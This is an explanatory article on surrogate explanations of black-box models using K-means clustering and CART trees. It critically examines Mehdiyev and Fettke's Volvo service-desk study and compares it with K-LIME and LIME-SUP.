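# Explaining the Regions of a Black-Box Model with Clustering and CART Decision Trees

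## What is a surrogate explanation, and what do clustering and CART contribute?

A surrogate explanation describes a complicated predictive model with a simpler one. An analyst collects the complicated model's outputs, fits a readable model to them, such as a small decision tree, and reads that model in place of the original. The practice is part of explainable artificial intelligence, the branch of machine learning research that tries to make model outputs understandable to the people who rely on them. Some methods first sort the cases into groups and then fit a separate tree to each group, so that no single tree has to describe the whole model.

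At Volvo's IT service desk in Belgium, the first line of support staff is supposed to resolve most incidents, but managers noticed that staff were passing easy ones to specialists in the second and third lines, a misuse of what the company calls "push-to-front". In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Process Mining*, Mehdiyev and Fettke (2020) trained a neural network on the incident log to identify such cases. The network gave one incident a score of 0.290, far below the cut-off of 0.9119, and so put it in the push-to-front class. A manager who wants to raise the matter with staff needs a reason, which the score does not provide, so Mehdiyev and Fettke offered a rule from a small tree. The rule covers incidents with no direct repeat of the status "accepted, in progress", more than 169 seconds since the start, medium impact, and less than 376 seconds since the previous event. For these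 incidents the tree's output is 0.267, close to the network's 0.290.

Lending raises the same need. Burkart and Huber (2020) observe in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* that hardly anyone asks for an explanation of an approved loan, while a rejected applicant has good use for one. Islam, Eberle and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches*, give an example using data from the US mortgage company Freddie Mac. Their rule predicts that a customer with a credit score of 748 or less who is also behind on payments will default. The cut-off is also of some practical use, since a score above 748 reverses the prediction. In that example the tree itself makes the predictions, whereas a surrogate tree looks the same on paper but describes some other model. Most of the difficulties with surrogates come from that difference.

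### Black boxes and their surrogates

A black box is a trained model whose outputs people can observe but whose workings they cannot follow. Volvo's neural network is one example. A random forest is another because it combines the outputs of many decision trees, and people can read a single short tree but not hundreds together. A post-hoc explanation explains a model after training without changing it.

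The alternative is to train a readable model from the start and use it to make the predictions. Islam and colleagues say that this usually reduces performance somewhat. Burkart and Huber report the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's objection that readable models often perform just as well on structured data with meaningful features, the sort of data that service desks and lenders hold. Where Rudin is right, a small tree can replace the black box and make a surrogate unnecessary.

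In Burkart and Huber's notation, ordinary supervised learning fits a model h to keep the average error between h(x) and y small, where x stands for the features of a case and y for its true label. Surrogate fitting instead fits a readable model w to keep the average error between w(x) and b(x) small, where b(x) is the output of the black box. Because the true label is no longer used, a good surrogate reproduces the black box's mistakes along with its successes, as it should, since its purpose is to describe the black box. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of training "oracle coaching", with the black box as the oracle, and adds that close agreement in outputs does not imply that the two models rely on similar decision structures.

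Explanations also differ in how much of the black box they cover. A global surrogate is meant to cover all inputs, a regional explanation covers a group of inputs, and a local explanation covers one input and its near surroundings. Narrower explanations can be useful because a complex model may use different features for different inputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that features that matter overall may not matter for a given case, and vice versa, and that it remains hard to find a global explanation of a complex model that is both readable and faithful. A regional surrogate has less behaviour to match than a global one, so it can be smaller while still explaining many cases. The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Mehdiyev and Fettke, for example, call their explanations local, although each of their trees covers a whole group of incidents.

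### Finding groups with K-means

Someone who wants one surrogate per region must first decide what the regions are. Clustering algorithms do this by putting together data points that lie close to each other, and the most common of them is K-means. It divides the data into K clusters and represents each by its centroid, the mean of the points in it. The quantity to minimise, in the notation of EPFL's *k-means*, a course page from the Swiss technical university, is the within-cluster sum of squares:

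W = Σⱼ Σ_{i in cluster j} ‖xᵢ − μⱼ‖²

Here xᵢ is a data point and μⱼ is the centroid of its cluster, so W is the sum of the squared distances from each point to its cluster's centroid. The algorithm starts with K provisional centroids and alternates between two steps. The assignment step puts each point in the cluster with the nearest centroid, and the update step moves each centroid to the mean of the points in its cluster. The algorithm stops when a round of both steps changes nothing.

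In an invented example, five incidents were opened 1, 2, 6, 8 and 10 hours ago, K is 2, and the centroids start at 1 and 2. The first assignment puts the 1-hour incident alone and the other four together, and the update moves the centroids to 1 and 6.5. W is now 35. The 2-hour incident is now closer to 1 than to 6.5, so it joins the 1-hour incident, and the centroids move to 1.5 and 8. W falls to 8.5. After that, no incident changes cluster, and the final clusters are {1, 2} and {6, 8, 10}.

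No step can raise W, so the procedure always stops, but it may stop at a local minimum, a grouping that neither step can improve although a better one exists. If the centroids in the example start at 3 and 9, the 6-hour incident is halfway between them. If the software assigns the tie to the lower centroid, the algorithm stops immediately with {1, 2, 6} and {8, 10}, where W is 16. Analysts usually run K-means from several starting points and keep the run with the lowest W. They also have to rescale features measured in different units, because distances add up across features and a duration in seconds would otherwise outweigh a three-level impact rating.

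The user must specify the number of clusters, K, according to the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning. W alone cannot determine the choice, because the lowest reachable W keeps falling as K grows and reaches zero when every point is its own cluster. One approach is to plot W against K and look for an "elbow" after which more clusters reduce W only slightly, though the elbow's location is often a matter of opinion. Another is to use the silhouette score, which compares a point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster and ranges from −1 to 1. An analyst who wants clusters for explanation can also pick the K that gives the best surrogates. K-LIME, a method that Mehdiyev and Fettke describe as close to theirs, fits a linear model in each cluster and chooses K based on the quality of those fits.

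Agglomerative clustering starts with every point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. Under Ward's criterion, a common definition of "closest", these are the two clusters whose merger increases the within-cluster sum of squares least. The analyst chooses the number of clusters afterwards.

### Fitting a tree with CART

CART, short for classification and regression trees, dates from a 1984 book by Leo Breiman and colleagues. It splits the data in two by a threshold on a single feature, then keeps splitting each part in the same manner, with a feature and threshold chosen for each split. The end nodes are called leaves, and all cases in a leaf receive the same prediction. A surrogate for a black box that produces scores needs the regression version, which predicts the mean score of the training cases in each leaf.

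To choose a split, CART tries every feature and, for each feature, every threshold that separates the cases in the node. For each candidate, it computes the remaining squared error, which is the sum of squared differences between each score and the mean score on its side of the split. It keeps the split with the lowest remaining error, which is also the one that reduces squared error the most. In the scikit-learn documentation for *sklearn.tree.DecisionTreeRegressor*, this criterion is described as variance reduction.

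Suppose that the black box gave the five incidents, in order of age, the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.4. Their mean is 0.6, and the squared error around that mean is 0.34. With age as the only feature, there are four places to split:

| Threshold | Scores of newer incidents | Scores of older incidents | Means | Squared error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 0.9 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.90 and 0.53 | 0.228 |
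| 4 hours | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.85 and 0.43 | 0.132 |
| 7 hours | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.80 and 0.30 | 0.040 |
| 9 hours | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.65 and 0.40 | 0.290 |

CART splits at 7 hours, which cuts the squared error from 0.34 to 0.04. The surrogate now predicts a score of 0.8 for incidents less than 7 hours old and 0.3 for all others.

K-means instead split the incidents between 2 and 6 hours. It can get stuck on CART's grouping, {1, 2, 6} and {8, 10}, but that grouping is the worse of the two by the K-means criterion. Both algorithms worked correctly, but K-means used only the ages, which place the 6-hour incident with the older ones, while CART also used the scores, which place it with the newer ones. A cluster of similar cases can therefore include cases that the black box scores differently.

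With several features, the search works the same way but takes longer, and CART repeats it inside each new part. Burkart and Huber note that the procedure is greedy, meaning that it does not revisit a feature and threshold once it has chosen them, so the finished tree may not be the best one of its size. Mairhöfer and colleagues point out that CART is also biased towards features with many possible split points, because these have more chances to produce a large drop by luck. At a service desk, a duration in seconds has thousands of possible thresholds, while an impact rating of low, medium or high has only a handful, so durations may appear in rules somewhat more often than they should.

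Without limits, CART keeps splitting until each leaf holds cases with identical scores or too few cases to divide. Such a tree can match the black box perfectly on the training cases and be as unreadable as the black box. The simplest remedy is a depth limit. A tree of depth three has at most eight leaves, and no rule in it has more than three conditions. The analyst can also require a minimum number of cases in every leaf, or prune the tree by growing a large one first and then removing the splits that improve the fit too little to justify the leaves they add. scikit-learn has a setting for each of these.

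Every such limit on the tree makes it resemble the black box less. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees* describes a tree as a piecewise constant approximation, which looks like a staircase on a graph. If the black box's score rises smoothly with a feature, a tree with two or three leaves approximates the rise coarsely, and a closer approximation needs more leaves and longer rules.

### Fidelity is not accuracy

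Fidelity is the closeness with which a surrogate reproduces the outputs of the black box on stated data. For numerical scores the usual measure is R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(bᵢ − sᵢ)² / Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²

In this formula, bᵢ is the black box's output for case i, sᵢ is the surrogate's output for the same case, and b̄ is the mean of the black box's outputs. The numerator is the surrogate's squared error, and the denominator is the squared error of always predicting the mean. An R² of 1 means perfect imitation, 0 means no improvement on the mean, and on new data R² can be negative. For the small tree above, R² is 1 − 0.04/0.34, or about 0.88. It would be about 0.61 for a surrogate that assigned each case the mean score of its K-means cluster, using the two clusters above.

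This calculation doesn't use the actual outcomes of the five incidents. Suppose a score above 0.5 means "the first line will solve it", but the first line solved only the two oldest incidents. The black box would then be wrong about all five, and the surrogate's R² would still be 0.88. Accuracy measures how well a model matches the real outcomes, while fidelity measures how well a surrogate matches the model. Mehdiyev and Fettke report both, testing the network against the real outcomes and using R² to compare the tree with the network. A high value for one doesn't guarantee a high value for the other. Since R² is an average over many cases, it can also be high when the surrogate is far off for some of them.

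### Explaining one prediction at a time

The best-known local surrogate is LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. It explains the output of a black box f for one case x by choosing a simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

The first term, L, is the squared difference between the outputs of f and g, summed over artificial variations on x. The weight πₓ makes each variation count for more the closer it lies to x. The second term, Ω, penalizes complexity, which could be measured by the depth of a tree or the number of features with a nonzero weight. LIME therefore looks for a simple model that behaves like the black box near one case. For a text, it creates the variations by deleting words at random, then runs the black box on what is left. The framework allows trees, though Ribeiro and colleagues used linear models with few features. A cluster tree like the one for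 Volvo is trained on real incidents instead of artificial ones, and the same tree serves every incident in its cluster.

An attribution is a list of scores rather than a rule. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes it as a vector with one entry for each feature the model uses. Shapley values, which come from game theory, are the leading example. In the version in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), a feature's score is the change in the expected output when its value becomes known, averaged over all the orders in which the features could become known. The scores add up to the difference between the average output and the output for the case being explained. If the average output is 0.6 and the output for this case is 0.3, the case's age might account for −0.25 and its impact rating for −0.05.

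An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how a model's output for one case would change if one feature varied and the rest stayed fixed. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed plotting these curves for all cases together because their average, the older partial dependence plot, can mislead. In one of their simulations, the average curve is almost flat, as if the feature did not matter, but the separate curves rise steeply in some cases and fall steeply in others, depending on whether a different feature is above or below zero.

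### The two jobs of a tree

Two regional statements about the feature in that simulation, one for each side of zero, would be correct, whereas a single global statement would be useless. A full explanation has to cover where each region lies and what the model does inside it. A tree can describe either, and its rules look much the same in both cases.

A tree that imitates the black box inside a region is trained on the cases in that region, with the black box's scores as its target. Its leaves hold scores, and R² against the black box measures its success. A tree that describes where a region lies is trained on all the cases, with their cluster labels as its target. It uses the classification version of CART, which looks for splits that leave each side as close as possible to a single label. Its leaves hold cluster names, and its success is the share of cases it puts in the right cluster.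 Even if it classifies every case correctly, it may give no information about the black box's scores.

The rule for the Volvo incident does only the first of these jobs. It comes from one cluster's tree and holds for the incidents in that cluster, but none of its four conditions determines which incidents belong to the cluster. K-means assigns each incident to the cluster with the nearest centroid and doesn't provide a rule that describes the assignment. An incident in another cluster could meet all four conditions and get a quite different score from that cluster's tree.

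Other methods find the regions and approximate the black box in different ways. In SLIM, one of the methods that Mairhöfer and colleagues compare, a tree's splits define the regions and a small additive model in each leaf approximates the black box. K-LIME uses clusters and linear models instead of a tree. A single CART tree fitted to the black box's scores over the whole data set does both by itself, since its paths define the regions and its leaf means approximate the scores there.

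## How does the cluster-then-tree method work, step by step?

The cluster-then-tree method first uses k-means to find the regions, then fits a separate tree to each region to approximate the scores. The Volvo study by Mehdiyev and Fettke is a complete example, from the raw log to the finished rule. They finished the manuscript in July 2020 and published it in 2021 as the first chapter of a Springer volume, *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence*.

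The method is for domain experts with little background in machine learning, who want to know whether a decision about one incident is justified and have limited interest in how the network computes it. It therefore ends in a rule about waiting times and impact levels, which service desk staff already use.

### The procedure

A neural network passes each case through a series of layers, and each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before. The last hidden layer is the one just before the output. For a case with features x, let h(x) be the list of numbers in that layer, its hidden activations, and let b(x) be the network's score. The method then runs as follows:

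1. Split the historical cases at random into a training set and a validation set.
2. Train the network on the training set, with the real outcomes as labels.
3. Run every validation case through the trained network and record h(x) and b(x).
4. Run K-means on the recorded activations, so that every validation case belongs to one of K clusters.
5. In each cluster, fit a regression tree that predicts b(x) from the original features x.
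6. Compute R² for each tree against the network's scores.
7. To explain a case, take its cluster's tree, follow the case from the top of the tree to a leaf, and write down the conditions on the way as a rule.

K-means uses only the activations, so it groups cases that the network treats alike. Mehdiyev and Fettke credit this idea to a 1999 paper by Rich Caruana and colleagues. After step 4, the method drops the activations, and the trees use only the original features and the scores. A tree fitted to the activations would produce conditions such as "unit 14 is above 0.3", which nobody at a service desk could use.

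All the incidents that Mehdiyev and Fettke explain come from the validation set, so each already has a cluster. Because K-means assigns each point to its nearest centroid, a new incident would first have to be run through the network and matched to the centroid nearest to its activations. The trees would stay the same.

Most parts of the method are replaceable. Mehdiyev and Fettke suggest linear models or other rule learners in place of the decision trees. If the black box is a random forest, which has no hidden layer, they suggest clustering the cases by the leaves they reach in the forest's trees. They did not try either variant.

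*TreeView* (2016), an earlier method, also combines clustering with a decision tree. It divides a layer's units into several sets and clusters the cases separately on each set, which gives every case a row of cluster labels. A single decision tree then predicts the network's output from those labels. *TreeView* thus uses clusters as the tree's input features, whereas Mehdiyev and Fettke use them to divide the cases among many trees. Because a path through the *TreeView* tree consists of cluster labels, additional models (random forests) are needed to relate those labels to the original features, which the Volvo rules refer to directly.

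### The network and its flags

Each row of Volvo's log records a change in an incident's status, along with the time, the impact level and the support team. Mehdiyev and Fettke turned such rows into features, including elapsed times and counts of n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive statuses. A sample incident in *VINST data set* (2012), Volvo IT's guide to the log, illustrates these features. The incident has the status "accepted, in progress" at 15:59:42 and again at 16:00:56, which counts as one direct repeat. It enters a queue at 16:45:48, which is 2,766 seconds after the first log entry and 2,692 seconds after the previous one.

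The guide also casts doubt on what the network learned to detect. Volvo IT uses "push to front" for its policy that the first line should resolve most incidents without help from the second or third line. Mehdiyev and Fettke use the term for the opposite, passing on easy incidents, and do not explain how they labelled the incidents. If their labels followed Volvo IT's definition, the network's "push-to-front" class would contain the incidents that the service desk handled correctly, and a manager would have nothing to raise with staff. The method works the same way under either definition, but the advice a manager would draw from a rule could be the reverse.

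Mehdiyev and Fettke trained an ordinary fully connected network on 80% of the cases and kept 20% for validation. As a standard precaution against memorising the training data, they used dropout, randomly switching off 10% of the inputs and 30% of the hidden units at a time. On the validation set, the network reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.94, which means it correctly ranks a random pair of incidents, one from each class, 94% of the time.

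They do not report how many rows they had. The public log contains 7,554 incidents and 65,533 events, so the validation set would have about 1,500 rows with one row per incident, or about 13,000 with one row per event. If they used one row per event, a random split would put rows from the same incident in both the training and validation sets, which could account for some of the 0.94.

A high score means an ordinary incident and a low score means push-to-front. Mehdiyev and Fettke put the cut-off at 0.9119, where the network makes errors at nearly the same rate in both classes: 10.7% of ordinary incidents and 10.5% of push-to-front ones fall on the wrong side. Their other headline figure is a precision of 0.9944. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, and the positive class here is the ordinary incidents. If p is the share of ordinary incidents in the validation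 set, then

0.9944 = 0.8934p / (0.8934p + 0.1054(1 − p))

which gives a p of about 0.954. Push-to-front incidents therefore make up only about 4.6% of the validation set, a figure that Mehdiyev and Fettke do not state. It also reproduces the value of 0.4704 that they report for the Matthews correlation coefficient, another accuracy measure, so the reported numbers are consistent with each other.

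Out of 1,000 incidents, about 46 are push-to-front. The network flags about 41 of them, but it also flags about 102 of the 954 ordinary ones, so only 29% of its flags are correct. Mehdiyev and Fettke conclude that the network can identify push-to-front incidents effectively. It does find most of them, but most of the flags a manager checked would be false. Any explanation that comes with a flag has to be useful despite that error rate.

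### Twenty-seven clusters

Mehdiyev and Fettke chose the number of clusters that maximised the network's average within-cluster accuracy at the 0.9119 cut-off. This gave 27 clusters in what they call their latest run.

Average cluster accuracy is an odd criterion for choosing K. Weighting clusters by size makes the average equal the network's overall accuracy, 0.8935, for every K. The average can vary with K only if all clusters count equally, and then it favors small clusters that happen to contain no errors. Suppose the network makes 10 errors on 100 incidents. Splitting off 10 incidents without errors produces clusters with accuracies of 100% and 88.9%, which average 94.4%. For the same network, splitting off 10 incidents with five errors among them produces accuracies of 50% and 94.4%, which average 72.2%.

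The method chooses the number of clusters without considering how well the trees fit, whereas K-LIME takes the fit of its surrogates into account. Using 27 clusters therefore may not give the most faithful trees or the shortest rules.

They also report a measure of how compact the clusters are. The total squared distance of the points from their overall mean, T, divides exactly into two parts:

T = W + B

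W is the within-cluster sum of squares. B is the between-cluster sum of squares: for each cluster, the squared distance from its centroid to the overall mean, multiplied by the number of points in the cluster. The share of variance that the clustering explains is B/T. Mehdiyev and Fettke report a between-to-within ratio of 0.915 and read it as 91.5% of total variance explained, but a ratio B/W of 0.915 would mean a much lower share. Their formulas for the two quantities also appear to be swapped, since the one labelled "between" measures distances from points to their own centroids. There are three ways to read the number:

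| What 0.915 stands for | Calculation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Between / within, as named in the text | 0.915 / 1.915 | 47.8% |
| Within / between, by the formulas as printed | 1 / 1.915 | 52.2% |
| Between / total | 0.915 | 91.5% |

The last reading is probably right, and the ratio misnamed, because only that reading matches the paper's interpretation. Even so, 91.5% would be weaker evidence than it sounds, because the share tends to rise with K, and 27 is a fairly large K. The share also describes distances between activations, so it can be high even when the trees, which never use the activations, fit badly.

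### One incident in cluster 7

The incident with the network score of 0.290 is number 18 in cluster 7, and it is the only one for which Mehdiyev and Fettke show a finished explanation. They picked it at random from the push-to-front incidents that the network had classified correctly. The sample incident from Volvo IT's guide, taken at its second entry, shows how the rule's four conditions apply:

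| Condition in the rule | Sample incident at 16:00:56 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| No direct repeat of "accepted, in progress" | One repeat | No |
| More than 169 seconds since the start | 74 seconds | No |
| Medium impact | Medium | Yes |
| Less than 376 seconds since the previous event | 74 seconds | Yes |

Even if the sample incident belonged to cluster 7, it would end in a different leaf. Incident 18 meets all four conditions. The tree's score of 0.267 differs from the network's by only 0.023. Both scores are far below the cut-off, so the two models agree on the class.

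In the printed explanation, Mehdiyev and Fettke describe the incident's path through the tree as left, left, left, but the rule has four conditions. A path with three turns passes only three splits, which can produce at most three conditions, so either the path is missing a turn or the rule has one condition too many. An expert checking the rule against the tree would notice this immediately.

Mehdiyev and Fettke also give the rule a "confidence" of 0.60, without defining the term. In rule learning, confidence usually means the share of cases meeting the conditions for which the conclusion holds. That definition works when the conclusion is a class, but here it is a score of 0.267, and it is unclear what it would mean for a score to hold in 60% of cases. Perhaps 60% of the incidents in the leaf really were push-to-front. If so, four in ten incidents that fit the rule were ordinary, which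 a manager would want to know before speaking to staff. The paper includes the figure because Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues had found that people consider a rule more plausible when they see its confidence, which makes the missing definition more important.

Alongside the rule, the user sees the two scores, the tree's R² and the incident's true label, which is available only because the incident is historical. For an open incident, the manager would have the flag and the rule but no way of knowing whether the flag was correct. For every 41 correct flags like the one on incident 18, the network raises about 102 false ones, and Mehdiyev and Fettke show no explanation for any of those. If the rules for false flags look just as reasonable, they cannot help a manager tell correct flags from false ones.

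### How much the R² of 0.908 proves

The main evidence that the tree describes the network is its R² of 0.908 in cluster 7. Mehdiyev and Fettke fitted the trees to the validation cases, which were new to the network, and computed R² for each cluster. They mention no further split, so they seem to have measured each tree on the same cases they used to build it.

A tree's R² on its own training cases never falls when a split is added, so it can overstate how well the tree would fit new cases. The size of the overstatement depends on the size of the cluster and of the tree. With one row per incident, the 27 clusters would average about 56 cases each. If the network's scores in a cluster of that size were unrelated to the features, a fixed set of eight leaves would still get an average R² of 7/55, or about 0.13. CART would get more, since it searches for splits that fit the training cases. Even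 so, a small tree would be unlikely to reach 0.908 by luck alone. The tree for cluster 7 has probably captured a real pattern in the network's scores, though its R² on new incidents would probably be lower, by an unknown amount.

The formula also appears to swap the definitions of the tree's score and the network's score, though this matters less. As printed, it would divide by the variation of the tree's scores instead of the variation of the network's scores. For a regression tree measured on its own training cases, a result of 0.908 from the printed formula would correspond to 0.916 from the usual one.

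A bigger gap is that Mehdiyev and Fettke computed an R² for every cluster but report only the one for cluster 7, with no average or range for the other 26. They picked the incident at random, so there is no reason to suspect that they chose a flattering cluster. But a random pick is more likely to land in a cluster with many correctly flagged incidents, and one value is little evidence about the other clusters in any case. A table giving each cluster's size, the number of leaves in its tree and its R² on held-out cases would have filled most of this gap.

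### What later work added

Mehdiyev and Fettke's discussion mainly covers future work. They want procedures for evaluating explanations, including tests with real users on real tasks, and they warn that the way a rule is presented can trigger cognitive biases in its readers. They do not mention the lack of held-out cases for the trees. They present their method as an improvement on methods like LIME, which they argue are unstable and computationally demanding, but they did not run LIME on the Volvo data for comparison.

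Two months after finishing the manuscript, the same two researchers used Shapley values and ICE plots instead of clusters and trees for a manufacturing process, in *Local Post-Hoc Explanations for Predictive Process Monitoring in Manufacturing* (2020). They had earlier listed SHAP, the standard software for Shapley values, among the methods whose weaknesses the cluster approach was meant to overcome. The manufacturing paper lists new methods to overcome those weaknesses as future work. One practical advantage of Shapley values and ICE plots is that they need only the outputs of a black box, whereas the Volvo method also needs access to its hidden layer.

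Their later literature review, *Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning Methods for Predictive Process Monitoring* (Mehdiyev, Majlatow and Fettke, 2023), contains no new test of the method. It describes the method as a variant of LIME and K-LIME for a specific type of model. It also mentions a 2019 study by Rehse and colleagues, who also used the last hidden layer to find similar cases but did not specify which readable model they fitted to them. The review notes that the Volvo study measured R² in each cluster but did not evaluate the individual explanations, on the grounds that decision trees are interpretable by nature. That reasoning assumes that users will understand the explanations, which would have to be tested with users. For example, a manager may be able to read all four conditions of the rule for incident 18 and still not be able to explain why together they should lead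 to push-to-front.

Such gaps are common in this field, known as predictive process monitoring. In the October 2025 journal version of their review, Mehdiyev and colleagues cover 107 papers and find that only 18 evaluated their explanations with quantitative or qualitative methods, and only two combined both. Tests with people are also rare. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) counts two earlier studies in the field that evaluated explanations on users. Such tests can be small. In one described in the review, Galanti and colleagues gave 20 participants 18 tasks to solve with the help of explanations, then asked them about the difficulty of the tasks and gave them usability questionnaires. A similar test of the Volvo rules could give service desk managers a mix of correct and false flags, with and without the rules, and count how many of each they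 accept.

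## Does clustering first do better than letting a tree find the regions?

The Volvo method uses 27 clusters and a separate tree for each, whereas a single CART tree fitted to the network's scores would find regions without the clustering step. Clustering first is worth the extra step only if it makes the explanations more faithful or shorter.

### A case where clustering helps, until it doesn't

Clustering can help when the effect of one feature depends on another. Suppose that a black box outputs f = x₁ · sign(x₂), so that raising x₁ raises the output when x₂ is positive and lowers it when x₂ is negative. With four values of x₁ and two of x₂, there are eight cases:

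| | x₁ = −2 | x₁ = −1 | x₁ = 1 | x₁ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ = 1 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| x₂ = −1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |

The mean output is 0, and the squared error around it is 20. Each row of the table averages 0, so a split on x₂ doesn't lower that error at any threshold. Each column also averages 0, so the same is true of a split on x₁. A tree with one split therefore has an R² of 0.

K-means with two clusters separates negative from positive values of x₁, because x₁ is more spread out than x₂. In the positive cluster, the outputs are 1 and 2 when x₂ is 1, and −1 and −2 when x₂ is −1. One split on x₂ now gives leaf means of 1.5 and −1.5, with a squared error of 1. The other cluster is a mirror image, so the total error is 2 and R² is 1 − 2/20, or 0.9. If the analyst first rescales the features to equal variance, K-means separates the cases by x₂ instead and the trees split on x₁, but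 R² is still 0.9.

A single tree of depth two can have the same four leaves. But CART picks one split at a time, and none of the four possible first splits lowers the error, so CART has no basis for choosing among them. Two of them (x₁ at 0 and x₂ at 0) lead to an R² of 0.9 after the second round of splits, while the other two, which cut off the cases at one end of x₁, lead to about 0.53. If the analyst has set CART to make only splits that lower the error, it doesn't split the data.

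This weakness of greedy search is well known from XOR problems, in which the answer depends on whether two features fall on the same side of their midpoints. *Breiman meets Bellman* (2023) proves that CART chooses its first split on such data at random, whereas a depth-two tree whose splits are chosen together makes no errors. Irrelevant features make the problem much worse. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) gives a lower bound on the error of any greedy tree when the true function is x₁x₂ and the other features are irrelevant. With 101 features, the bound implies that a greedy tree trained on up to 8.4 million cases would still leave at least half of the variance unexplained on average.

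Both results depend on the effects cancelling exactly. If the black box in the example adds 0.1 · x₂ to its output, a split on x₂ lowers the error by only 0.08 out of 20.08, but no other split lowers it at all, so CART splits on x₂ first and reaches 0.9. Effects probably seldom cancel exactly in models trained on real data, though with many features and few cases, chance differences can hide a small reduction in error.

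K-means, however, can divide the cases by a feature that the black box ignores. Suppose each of the eight cases occurs twice, once with a third feature x₃ = −10 and once with x₃ = 10, and the black box ignores x₃. K-means now divides the sixteen cases by x₃, because the largest distances are along that feature. Each cluster contains the original eight cases, so a single split again achieves nothing and R² falls back to 0. Adding 0.1 · x₂ to the output, which solved the problem for CART, doesn't help here because K-means never uses the output.

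Rescaling helps only partly. Once all the features have equal variance, dividing the cases by x₂ gives the same within-cluster sum of squares as dividing them by x₃, so R² is either 0.9 or 0, depending on the starting centroids. If two irrelevant features always rose and fell together, dividing the cases by those features would give a lower sum of squares than dividing them by x₂. Using more clusters can also help. With four clusters on the raw values, K-means divides each half of the data by the sign of x₁, and R² returns to 0.9, but the explanation then has eight leaves when four would be enough.

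### K-LIME and LIME-SUP

The comparison closest to a direct test of the two approaches fits linear models in the regions instead of CART trees. Hall, Gill and colleagues (2017) describe the clustering method, K-LIME, in *Machine Learning Interpretability with H2O Driverless AI*. K-LIME is part of a commercial package for automated machine learning. It fits a linear model to each K-means cluster and chooses the K that gives these models the highest combined R². For clusters with fewer than 20 cases, it uses the linear model fitted to the whole data set.

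An explanation from K-LIME is a sum. H2O's user guide, *Interpreting a Model*, has an example in which a loan applicant has a debt-to-income ratio of 30, a credit score of 600 and savings of 1,000. The local model calculates the risk of default as

0.1 + 0.01 · 30 + 0.0005 · 600 + 0.0002 · 1,000 = 0.9

while the black box's output is 0.85. The ratio and the credit score contribute 0.3 each and the savings 0.2. (The coefficients can only be for illustration, since higher savings would hardly raise the risk of default.)

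H2O's software can filter out some irrelevant features before clustering. According to *Interpreting a Model*, it ranks the features by their importance in a random forest fitted to the black box's outputs, and by default K-means uses at most the top quarter. The clustering therefore uses some information about the black box. With six or fewer features, however, K-means uses all of them, so it would still use x₃ in the example above.

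Hu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Locally Interpretable Models and Effects based on Supervised Partitioning (LIME-SUP)*, proposed letting a tree choose the regions. They worked in model risk at the bank Wells Fargo, where reviewers have to check whether a model's behaviour makes business sense. They objected that K-means can give different regions from different starting points and doesn't use the model being explained. They also thought people in business would find its regions less intuitive than the rectangular ones a tree produces.

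The main version of LIME-SUP starts with one linear model for all the cases. For each candidate split, it fits a linear model on each side and adds up the squared errors, then keeps the split with the lowest total. It repeats this within each part until the fit is good enough or the tree reaches its depth limit. It then prunes the tree on validation data and refits the linear models with a penalty that removes weak features.

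In the worked example, this criterion breaks the tie between splits that CART could not break. A linear model fitted to all the cases explains none of the variation in the output. After a split on x₂, the output is exactly x₁ on one side and −x₁ on the other, so two linear models fit it without error. No other split does as well, and a split on x₃ gains nothing, however x₃ is scaled. LIME-SUP therefore finds the right two regions in one step. CART failed because it predicts a single average on each side, and the averages are equal even though the slopes are opposite.

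A second version, LIME-SUP-D, calculates how fast the black box's output changes with each feature at each case, then fits an ordinary tree to these slopes. In the example, the slope for x₁ is 1 when x₂ is positive and −1 when x₂ is negative, so even CART can separate the two regions. The outputs of black boxes made of trees move in jumps, so Hu and colleagues first fitted a neural network to those outputs and took the slopes from the network.

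### The 2018 comparison

Hu and colleagues simulated 50,000 cases with a yes-or-no outcome and six independent, normally distributed features. The log-odds of a "yes" were

−1 + 0.5x₁ + 1.5(x₂ − 1)₊ − 0.5x₃² + 0.5x₄(x₅ + x₆)

where (x₂ − 1)₊ is x₂ − 1 if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The black box was a gradient boosting model, which adds up many small trees. LIME-SUP used a tree of depth three, so it had eight regions, and their own implementation of K-LIME used eight clusters on standardised features. They tried K-means with three ways of measuring distance, and they repeated the comparison on two sets of the bank's own data. The R² values are for held-out test cases:

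| Data | LIME-SUP | Best K-means version | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 50,000 cases | 0.831 | 0.679 | 47% |
| Personal loans, about 37,000 cases | 0.754 | 0.588 | 40% |
| Home lending, 1 million cases | 0.975 | 0.962 | 34% |

The tree's regions also made sense. In the simulation it split first on x₃ near 0, where the squared term turns from rising to falling, then on x₄, which interacts with two other features, and then on x₂. It never split on x₁, whose effect is the same everywhere, and the local models estimated that effect to be close to its true value of 0.5. With K-LIME, only the coefficients for x₁ had a clear interpretation.

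K-means still did far better than using no regions. A single linear model for all the cases had an R² of about 0.27, so k-means achieved nearly three quarters of the tree's improvement over that model. It did so even though the simulated data have no separate groups, and Hu and colleagues remark that clustering such data is not meaningful. The loan data are better evidence because real customers may well fall into groups, and the gap between k-means and the tree was just as wide there. However, Hu and colleagues call the details proprietary, so nobody outside the bank can check whether the customers did fall into groups.

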